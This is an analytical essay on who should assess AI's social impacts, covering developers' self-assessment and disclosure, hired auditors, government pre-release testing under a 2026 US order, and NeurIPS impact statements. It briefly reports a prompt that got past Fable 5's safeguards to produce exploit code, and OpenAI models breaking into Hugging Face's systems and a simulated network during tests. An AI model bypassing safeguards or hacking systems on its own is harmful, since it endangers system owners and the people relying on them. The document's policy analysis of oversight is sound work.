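These frameworks and laws mostly concern catastrophes. OpenAI's systemic risks include the chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose welfare offices across a country use the same model, and its mistakes cost a million claimants $2,000 each. The $2 billion total probably wouldn't count, because it comes from a million separate decisions. The slow decline of translation as a trade wouldn't count either.

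Harmful manipulation is the category closest to wider effects on society, since it includes election interference, but it is also the least developed. OpenAI has no tiers for it yet, calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after launch may work better than tests beforehand. That may well be right, because a tester can't easily simulate an election, but it means developers can learn little about manipulation from a pre-release assessment.

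Benefits get even less attention. OpenAI mentions in its introduction that its models bring significant benefits, but its process doesn't include estimating them or identifying who would receive them. If the company held back a model that would have helped doctors find more tumours, its risk assessment wouldn't show the loss. A full impact assessment would have to count benefits as well as risks, which none of these rules calls for.

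### What developers publish about social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what developers disclose about less catastrophic effects. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They searched these for the seven model-level effects that Solaiman and colleagues had identified.

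Each report got a score from 0 to 3 for each of the seven. A 0 meant the developer had published nothing on the subject, and a 1 meant a vague mention, such as "we check for bias". A report with concrete results but little explanation of the method got a 2, and one with enough detail to understand the test properly got a 3. For environmental and financial costs, a developer could get a 1 just for naming its hardware, since others can use that to estimate the costs. The researchers also interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations.

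On average, developers scored 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. In the same paper's tables, however, the 186 release reports alone average about 0.56. The figure of 0.77 fits the tables only if it includes studies that developers published later, which tend to be more detailed. So developers do worse than the overall average suggests at release, when an impact assessment should be ready.

The comparison is also unfair to developers because a release report gets a zero for every subject it leaves out, while an outside study of bias gets no zero for ignoring energy use. About two-thirds of the release scores (873 of 1,302) are zeros for omitted subjects. When developers do cover a subject at release, they average about 1.7. Their main failing is leaving subjects out, followed by giving too little detail on the subjects they cover.

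The table gives the results by subject. The average scores combine the figures for companies, universities, governments and non-profits, weighted by the number of models from each.

| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score at release | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.70 | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.92 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 0.72 | 386 |
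| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.66 | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 0.28 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.54 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.12 | 0 |

Google scored an average of 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. xAI scored zero on everything for all three of its models.

Reuel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between providers, countries and years. For six of the seven subjects, a developer's odds of a higher score were between about 9 and 100 times lower than an outsider's. The researchers write that the gap holds for all seven, but their estimate for labour is close to zero and extremely uncertain. No outsider had published any results on labour, so there was nothing to compare.

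That zero is good evidence that developers have to take part. An outsider can test a model for stereotypes by asking it questions, but the answers won't reveal where the training data came from or what training cost. Nor will they reveal how many people labelled the data, in which countries, or what they earned. Some information is unavailable even to the developer. One interviewee mentioned computing suppliers who won't disclose where their data centres are, which makes emissions hard to estimate because they depend on the local electricity supply.

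Reporting has also got worse. Averaged over a year's releases, the score for environmental costs fell from about 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in 2025. The score for bias fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, but much less steadily; it was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third. Only 17 of the models date from 2022, and they came from a different mix of developers, which may explain part of the change. But some companies also report less than they used to. Meta published detailed bias results for its models up to Llama 2, but mentioned bias only vaguely with its most recent release in the study.

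Developers have reported their environmental impact before, so they can't blame a lack of methods when they don't report it. An interviewee at a company said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that firms "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that companies were playing down bias because of the political climate. But even a willing developer would struggle to evaluate privacy and labour, because hardly any reliable methods exist yet.

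The study scores only how much detail developers publish, so a thorough description of a bad test gets a 3, while a developer that runs excellent tests but doesn't publish the results gets a 0. The low averages therefore show that developers tell the public little, but they don't show how much developers assess in private. One interviewee at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This suggests that many of the missing tests were never run, but it is one person's account, and the researchers found their interviewees through their own contacts.

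Some information does come out later. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing the model. By then, a hospital or welfare office choosing a model had probably already decided.

### The conflict of interest

The obvious objection is that a company that wants to launch a product shouldn't judge whether the launch is safe. This problem would remain even if everyone involved were honest, though people often describe it as a worry about dishonesty.

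Suppose a company can launch a model now or spend three months fixing a fault that has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion in harm, an expected harm of $100 million. Waiting would cost the company $50 million in sales and its customers $20 million in lost benefits. Society as a whole should prefer to wait, since waiting costs $70 million and saves $100 million. But suppose the company would pay only a tenth of the damage, perhaps because it would go bankrupt after the first $200 million. Then waiting costs it $50 million and saves it $10 million, so it launches even though it has estimated the risk correctly.

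Wishful thinking can make this worse. If the company's staff put the chance of harm at 2%, the expected harm falls to $40 million, and launching now looks best for everybody. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. A team that has worked on a model for a year may just find the reassuring test results more convincing. (All these figures are invented.)

The conflict also affects what developers assess. They most often cover sensitive content, such as hate speech. An academic interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said this is because companies worry about toxic output, which is more likely to embarrass them than unequal performance. A chatbot that works slightly worse for speakers of a minority language may harm more people than one that insults a customer, but it usually doesn't make the news.

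Defenders of self-assessment reply that companies also have selfish reasons to be careful, because a disaster would ruin their reputation and bring lawsuits. There is some evidence that companies can reach conclusions they would rather avoid. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself rated Astra "Critical" and that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. Still, customers may take a "Critical" rating as proof of how capable a model is, so the rating may hurt the company less than it seems to. A company also has much less reason to publish that its model works badly for a small group of claimants.

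Another reply is to separate the roles inside the company, as the EU Code does. This probably helps with wishful thinking, since the people checking the model haven't spent a year building it. It does less to address who bears the harm. Under OpenAI's policy, the leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation and also has to worry about sales.

A third reply is to make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the example, a company that expected to pay for all of it would save $100 million by waiting, so it would fix the fault without being told to. But this works only if courts can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay. Neither is likely when the harm is spread over a million small decisions.

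### Promises that a company can withdraw

Even an honest and careful assessment is worth less if the company can change the rule it applies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if other developers did not. Its main reason was that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

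This argument compares a pause with what rivals would do anyway. If they would reach the same abilities within three months, a pause prevents at most three months of harm, and the company that paused loses some of its influence over what happens next. Whether that is right depends on what rivals would really do, which is hard to know. Every developer can also make the same argument about every other. A promise to pause that lapses under fierce competition is missing when it is most needed. A promise to pause if others do would be easier to keep, but somebody would have to check that the others had really stopped.

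OpenAI also began rewriting its rules, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the top threshold for hacking ability, Constantin reports. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* adds that the company considered the original text, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI paused some training as well.

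OpenAI's explanation is reasonable. People writing in 2023 could hardly have planned for such models, and a framework that never changed would soon be useless. But a company that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches their limit is also choosing the standard its own model must meet. The new rules appear to be stricter in this case, though OpenAI could have loosened them instead, and critics would have had few means of stopping it other than bad publicity.

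The law now makes it somewhat harder for developers to withdraw their commitments. Under SB 53, a developer has to follow its published framework while that framework is in force. OpenAI can still weaken its rules, but it commits to publishing any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Commitments that go beyond the law are most at risk. OpenAI keeps these in the Preparedness Framework, partly so that it can keep developing them as it sees fit.

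### Letting outsiders in

Developers seem to accept that their own assessments aren't enough. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment and can talk to employees. The rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and what the assessors may publish. This access addresses the problem that outsiders can't see enough. But OpenAI set up the programme and could presumably end it, so it shares the weakness of other voluntary promises.

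OpenAI has also asked governments to strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before deployment and to support independent assessment. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. So even a leading developer doesn't claim that self-assessment is enough. The disagreement is more about how much outsiders should be able to see and whether they should be able to block a release.

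Finding independent people may be difficult in such a small field. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and twelve others, recommends that governments check what companies claim. One of the thirteen has since moved to Anthropic, and a member of the paper's advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The paper discloses both moves in its list of authors.

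## The view that outside auditors or governments should assess

The main argument for outside assessment is independence. An outside assessor loses no sales by recommending a delay and has less reason for wishful thinking than the team that built the model.

Independence also makes good results easier to believe. A hospital can't tell whether a start-up tested its cancer software honestly, so it has to discount whatever the start-up reports. If an assessor the hospital trusts reaches the same conclusion, both patients and a careful start-up benefit. This is probably one reason developers have begun to ask for outside assessors.

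People who favour outside assessment have three different arrangements in mind: auditors the developer hires, a public institute that tests models, and an authority that licenses models as drug regulators license medicines.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the assessor can see | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | The developer |
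| Public testing institute | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The developer |
| Licensing authority | Taxpayers, often with fees from applicants | Whatever the law makes applicants hand over | The authority |

In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works for a stated use and that its benefits outweigh its risks before it can sell the drug. The evidence usually comes from trials on patients, and if it is missing, the FDA does not approve the drug. An AI licensing authority modeled on the FDA would have to weigh benefits as well as harms, which auditors and testing institutes rarely do.

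Cancer software fits the pattern well, and American and European regulators already treat much of it as a medical device. A general-purpose model fits badly because it has no stated use, and nobody can run a trial of its effects on translators or elections before it is released. An authority would have to either license uses one at a time or check the whole model for a short list of dangers. Most proposals for frontier models take the second approach.

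### Public testing before release

Governments began by testing models with the developers' permission. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these early agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

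Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and has no power to stop a release either. On December 1, 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The conditions favoured the models, because they ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking.

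That is useful because someone with no stake in the rating has now checked it. But the result is about the model, and a reader can't tell from it how many hospitals will be attacked after the release, or how many will use the same models to fix their software first.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a broader testing arrangement. He had rejected a stronger draft on May 21, hours before the planned signing, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). BGR writes that he reportedly did so after David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises him on AI, raised concerns. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the period for reviewing a model shrank from 90 days to 30.

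The order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), is about hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test, how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", some of whom the developer and the government choose together. All of this is voluntary, and a separate clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

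The order's test does not cover bias, privacy, jobs, elections or biological weapons. The only kind of benefit included is stronger security for critical infrastructure, which the early partners are supposed to provide. A power company, for example, might get the model in time to fix its own weaknesses before attackers find them. A welfare office could not learn from the result whether the model would treat its claimants fairly.

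The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's framework also leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. Publishing a model's weights is the only kind of release that a developer can't reverse.

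The government completed the framework in early August and kept it secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. In September a coalition sent the president a letter, available from the AI policy advocacy group ARI (2026), asking him to publish the framework. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn from them. The reason for not telling the public which models the framework covers is less clear.

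### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems could use it.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.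 The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that researchers at Amazon had found a prompt that got past Fable's safeguards. The prompt led the model to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to older and weaker models, and all of them could write the same code.

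If those tests are right, the withdrawal protected hardly anybody. The proper baseline is what an attacker could do without Fable, and that attacker could have used a cheaper model for the same job. Meanwhile, customers and defenders lost access to Fable for more than two weeks. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government has not published its side. The claim that CAISI researchers agreed the safeguards were extremely strong also comes from Anthropic.

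The government cleared Mythos for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's announcement contains no estimate of the harm avoided or the work lost, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a good trade.

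The episode suggests that testing before release may not settle whether a model is safe. The US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal method for getting past them. One company's later report of a narrow method outweighed all of that testing.

### Is it a licensing system?

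*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

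But no law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. An article in Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created a permit system without an existing statute to rely on or a new one from Congress. Courts would quickly stop an attempt that lacked plausible legal backing.

Conner seems right about how companies will behave, but "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for a drug licence knows what to prove and roughly how long the decision will take, and can challenge a refusal. Anthropic had none of this in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government has created the worst form of licensing, because it acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the secrecy leaves open which models the framework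 covers, who may read it, and whether developers may still share models with other governments.

### The White House Accord

The administration next relied on hired auditors. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The accord is legally voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

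The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By December 31, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

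The auditors therefore start work up to a month before the standards are due, and they have no set date to finish. Each company writes its own standards, and an auditor could find that a company follows them perfectly without judging whether they are any good. The commitments concern safety controls, so an auditor who kept to them would have no reason to ask how a release affects jobs or whether it would benefit patients.

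Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited audits and would gain from a rule that required them, but the problem is real. Without an agreed qualification for auditors, a company can meet the December deadline by hiring almost any firm it likes.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Supporters of mandatory rules consider all this incomplete. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order contains the framework of a workable system, but that making it voluntary was a mistake. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, told CGTN (2026) that the government must be able to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

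Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to write such a power into law. Anthropic called for this even on the day of the withdrawal, provided the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation with five main parts. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer that built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

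The plan moves the decisive check from release to training. This makes sense for the dangers Amodei has in mind. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, before a licence to release them would have applied. But the plan addresses the risks of a few very capable models. It wouldn't produce an estimate of their benefits, and it wouldn't cover a start-up's cancer software.

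Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, usually to keep out competitors. The suspicion has some basis, because a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for smaller companies. If complying cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $100 million. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it has been preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

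However, the plan applies only to frontier developers, so most start-ups would be exempt. A compulsory wait would hurt the leading developer most, though it could also hurt a smaller company just as it caught up. Sacks's praise for the accord weakens his position more. He said that under it the companies were "accepting responsibility", but it lets the largest developers write their own standards and pick their own auditors. If industry influence over the rules is the problem, a law that Congress debates in public should worry him less than the accord.

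### How outside assessment can fail

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supports third-party assessment but thinks lawmakers can easily get it wrong. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes three dangers. Assessors may overlook the most consequential ways harm occurs, they may neglect the harms that affect people most, or the system may protect AI companies more than it protects people. The group's example is New York City's audit law for hiring software, which was apparently too narrow to change much.

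The American arrangements of 2026 already show signs of the first two. An auditor who examined only the finished model would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face. Hacking gets by far the most attention, although most people are more likely to encounter a model in a benefits office or a job application than in a cyberattack.

The third danger is that courts could treat an auditor's certificate as proof that the developer took reasonable care. Someone suing over a wrong refusal would then be worse off than if nobody had audited the model. Loose language makes this more likely. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, argues that vague terms enable "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks.

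### What outsiders get to see

Bogen's team sorted hundreds of assessment methods by breadth and by the assessor's independence. They concluded that each method involves a tradeoff between access and credibility, because insiders see more but outsiders are easier to believe.

Placing outside evaluators inside the company is an attempt to combine independence with access. In September 2026, more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its terms, evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, their findings and the access they had. Companies should bring in several organisations and let them report where they disagree. That last condition is good because a single agreed report can hide that one evaluator thought the model was too dangerous.

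Developers envision a more limited role for outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal assessments of what a model can do and of its safeguards. Outsiders may confirm the company's claims or add expertise "where appropriate". The company has by then already chosen the questions, so an outsider might confirm that a model won't help build a weapon but not learn that the model was never tested in Bengali.

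Access is also of little use without enough time and a clear purpose. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that giving evaluators access doesn't by itself produce useful results. Thirty days may be enough for a good hacking test, but society-level effects can take years to appear, so even a licensing authority with every company document couldn't observe them before release.

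### Whether outsiders know enough

The NSA is well suited to judging how well a model can break into computers, but it has no particular knowledge of medicine, welfare or labour markets. A public body that had to assess societal effects in general would need economists, doctors and people who have worked in a benefits office, and would probably need different experts for each release.

Private assessors have no common training yet. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes their work as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reports that supporters want to make it a profession. Accountants and building inspectors have qualifications and standards, so their clients know roughly what an audit or inspection includes.

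In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) try to set out what such a professional would do. Their assessor interviews everyone involved with a system, from managers to the people it affects, then grades each stage of the work against a table of good practice and writes a report with recommendations. The process starts early, while changes are still easy to make, and covers how the organisation worked as well as what the system does.

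Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that labels business documents in a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the method is usable in different organisations and reveals problems specific to each system. This is encouraging for products with a known use, but the researchers applied the method themselves, so it is unclear how well an ordinary auditor could use it. They also define a third party as anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system, which might include a colleague from another department.

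### Who pays the assessor

In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the agreement, it said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has also partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. The evaluators' open letter would probably rule out this arrangement, since it asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess.

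The letter also forbids payment that depends on the findings. This removes the most direct financial pressure on auditors, but the prospect of repeat work can still discourage a harsh report. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million per assessment and hopes for four more from the same developer, worth $8 million in all. If a harsh report lowers the chance of getting that work from 90% to 50%, the auditor's expected income falls by $3.2 million.

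Non-profit evaluators can have the same problem without taking any money, because they need access for their next study. Bak-Coleman (2026) finds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AI Evaluator Forum's longer standard on independence can't deal with the promise of future access. He adds that the standard's employment rules miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

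The field is also small. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman notes that a board member of the evaluator METR was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. OpenAI has invited both groups to assess its models, so their opinions may be less independent than they look. But shared staff and funders don't show that any particular finding is wrong, and some ties are hard to avoid because assessors need prior experience with frontier models.

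The best evidence that payment matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report a dirty factory as clean, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment.

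The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. This looks like the most promising answer to the payment problem. It would work best for tests that others can repeat, as with a pollution reading. If an auditor predicts that a model will do little damage to the translation trade, nobody can check the prediction for years.

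### A power to block releases

Public funding frees assessors from the developer's control but lets politicians interfere. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Conner, from the other side of politics, imagines a government giving one party early access to a new model before an election, or delaying one company's model while a competitor that the president's family has invested in goes ahead.

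The June withdrawal shows how hard it would be to prove misuse. Bove recounts that earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Commerce Department may have sincerely worried about hacking, or the administration may have wanted to punish a company it disliked. The letter contained no reasons, so it gives little indication of which motive was behind the withdrawal.

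This is a strong argument against a power to block releases for unstated reasons, but a weaker one against a licensing law, since the government removed two models without such a law. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions only with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would add free-speech protections to any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

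Honest officials can also block too much. In the earlier example, fixing a fault cost the company and its customers $70 million. If the fault had only a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in harm, the expected harm would be $20 million, and the company should release the model without the fix. But an official who approves it may have to answer publicly for a disaster, while the customers who would have gained from an earlier launch mostly won't know what they missed, so the official will probably wait. Under a licensing law, the authority can keep a model off the market just by not answering the application. If the developer could release the model after a fixed deadline unless the authority had refused in writing, the authority would at least have to give a reason for blocking it.

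## The view that research should be assessed by funders and conferences

Auditors and licensing authorities usually need a finished system to examine. By the time one exists, researchers have often published the methods behind it, and anybody can build on them. Some people therefore want the assessment to happen during the research. They would give the job to funders, who can withhold grants, and to conferences, which can reject papers. Both have power over researchers because a computer scientist's career depends heavily on grants and on papers at a few leading conferences.

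### What human-subjects review leaves out

Researchers at American universities who study people already need ethical approval from an institutional review board (IRB), which checks the risks to participants. The system goes back to the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated.

Institutional review boards protect research participants, but not the people whom the findings may affect later. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, attribute this gap to a federal rule that requires boards to disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Many boards also don't review projects that study an algorithm rather than people.

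Suppose a team develops a sensor that detects stress in office workers. A research ethics board would ask whether the volunteers had consented and whether their data were safe. It wouldn't ask what happens when employers buy the sensor to find out which staff are struggling, although that could affect far more people than the study did.

The rule has a justification, because a board that could refuse a study over what others might do with the findings would have a lot of power over what universities investigate. But the rule makes nobody in particular responsible for the later effects, and many researchers don't notice this gap. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 current or former company-lab researchers for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*. All but two confused research integrity and the protection of participants with the effects of the research on society.

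### The NeurIPS experiment

In March 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers in computer science, who judge papers before a conference or journal accepts them, examine a paper's likely negative effects as well as its positive ones. The proposal needed no new law or agency. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), its aims included making these effects more transparent and encouraging research on how to reduce the harm.

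NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried a version of this in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a section on its good and bad consequences for society. This "broader impact" section didn't count toward the page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical work could write that it didn't apply to them.

The organisers were unclear about what would happen to a bad statement. They promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers allowed them to reject papers on ethical grounds. Reviewers could flag a paper, and if its technical reviews were strong, a group of ethics advisers looked at it. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the advisers looked at 13 papers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact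 section or removed problematic data.

Researchers submitted more than 9,000 papers that year, so the advisers saw about one in 700. That number alone doesn't show whether the rest were harmless or whether the reviewers, mostly technical experts, missed problems.

The organisers of the 2021 conference dropped the separate section. According to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), the organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how to discuss it. Authors now filled in a checklist, which also covered matters such as whether others could reproduce the results. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Any such discussion now counted toward the page limit. Authors got an extra page, but they could use it for more results instead. The question also did not mention benefits,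 so authors could answer yes without weighing benefits against harms.

Several other big AI conferences have since introduced similar requirements, and the argument about NeurIPS continues. In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) call the NeurIPS impact statement defunct and want the organisers to reconsider, because they think a long checklist makes ethics look like bureaucracy.

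Music technology conferences have tried both optional and compulsory ethics statements. In 2024 ISMIR, a conference on music and computing, offered authors an optional extra page for ethics, and 37 of 133 papers (28%) used it. Eight of the 37 statements had little to do with effects on society. Six of those eight only reported approval from a review board, the same confusion that Deng and colleagues found. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, makes a statement compulsory, and 49 of its 50 AI papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. But most of these statements dealt with funding, consent and conflicts of interest, because the conference asks for those topics in its instructions.

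When conferences require a statement, researchers mostly write about whatever the instructions mention, so a conference that wants to hear about society-level effects has to ask about them explicitly. In 2026 the open questions seem to be what conferences should ask and whether anybody will act on the answers, more than whether conferences should ask at all.

### What authors wrote and left out

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at the 2020 conference. The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Authors opted out in about 10% of papers.

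Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. Words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Counting words is a crude measure, because an author can predict a benefit or a harm without using any of these words, but the result fits what Nanayakkara and colleagues found when they read 300 statements closely. Some authors mentioned no harm, and others wrote that nobody would be worse off. Many discussed only technical effects, such as a more efficient algorithm, without explaining what the improvement would mean for people.

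The table shows how many of the 300 statements mentioned each subject.

| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs | 6% |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% |

Almost two-thirds of the statements mentioned who might be affected. Only about 10% mentioned when, and these were rarely more precise than "immediate" or "in the long run". About a quarter mentioned who should deal with the problems, sometimes the researchers themselves and sometimes companies, policymakers or the work's eventual users.

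Some authors argued that their method only improved on existing ones and so wouldn't make misuse much easier. For any single paper, that may well be right. But if fifty papers in turn each cut the cost of producing a convincing fake video by 5%, together they cut it by 92%, even though every author could honestly write that their own paper changed very little. A conference that reads each statement separately won't notice the combined effect.

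Most authors didn't put much work into the statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of these authors had spent less than two hours on the statement. More than 75% believed that the conference ignored the statements completely, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise for making them think about the effects of their work. The sample is small and consists of volunteers. Still, if authors believe that nobody will take a statement into account, it makes sense for them to write it quickly.

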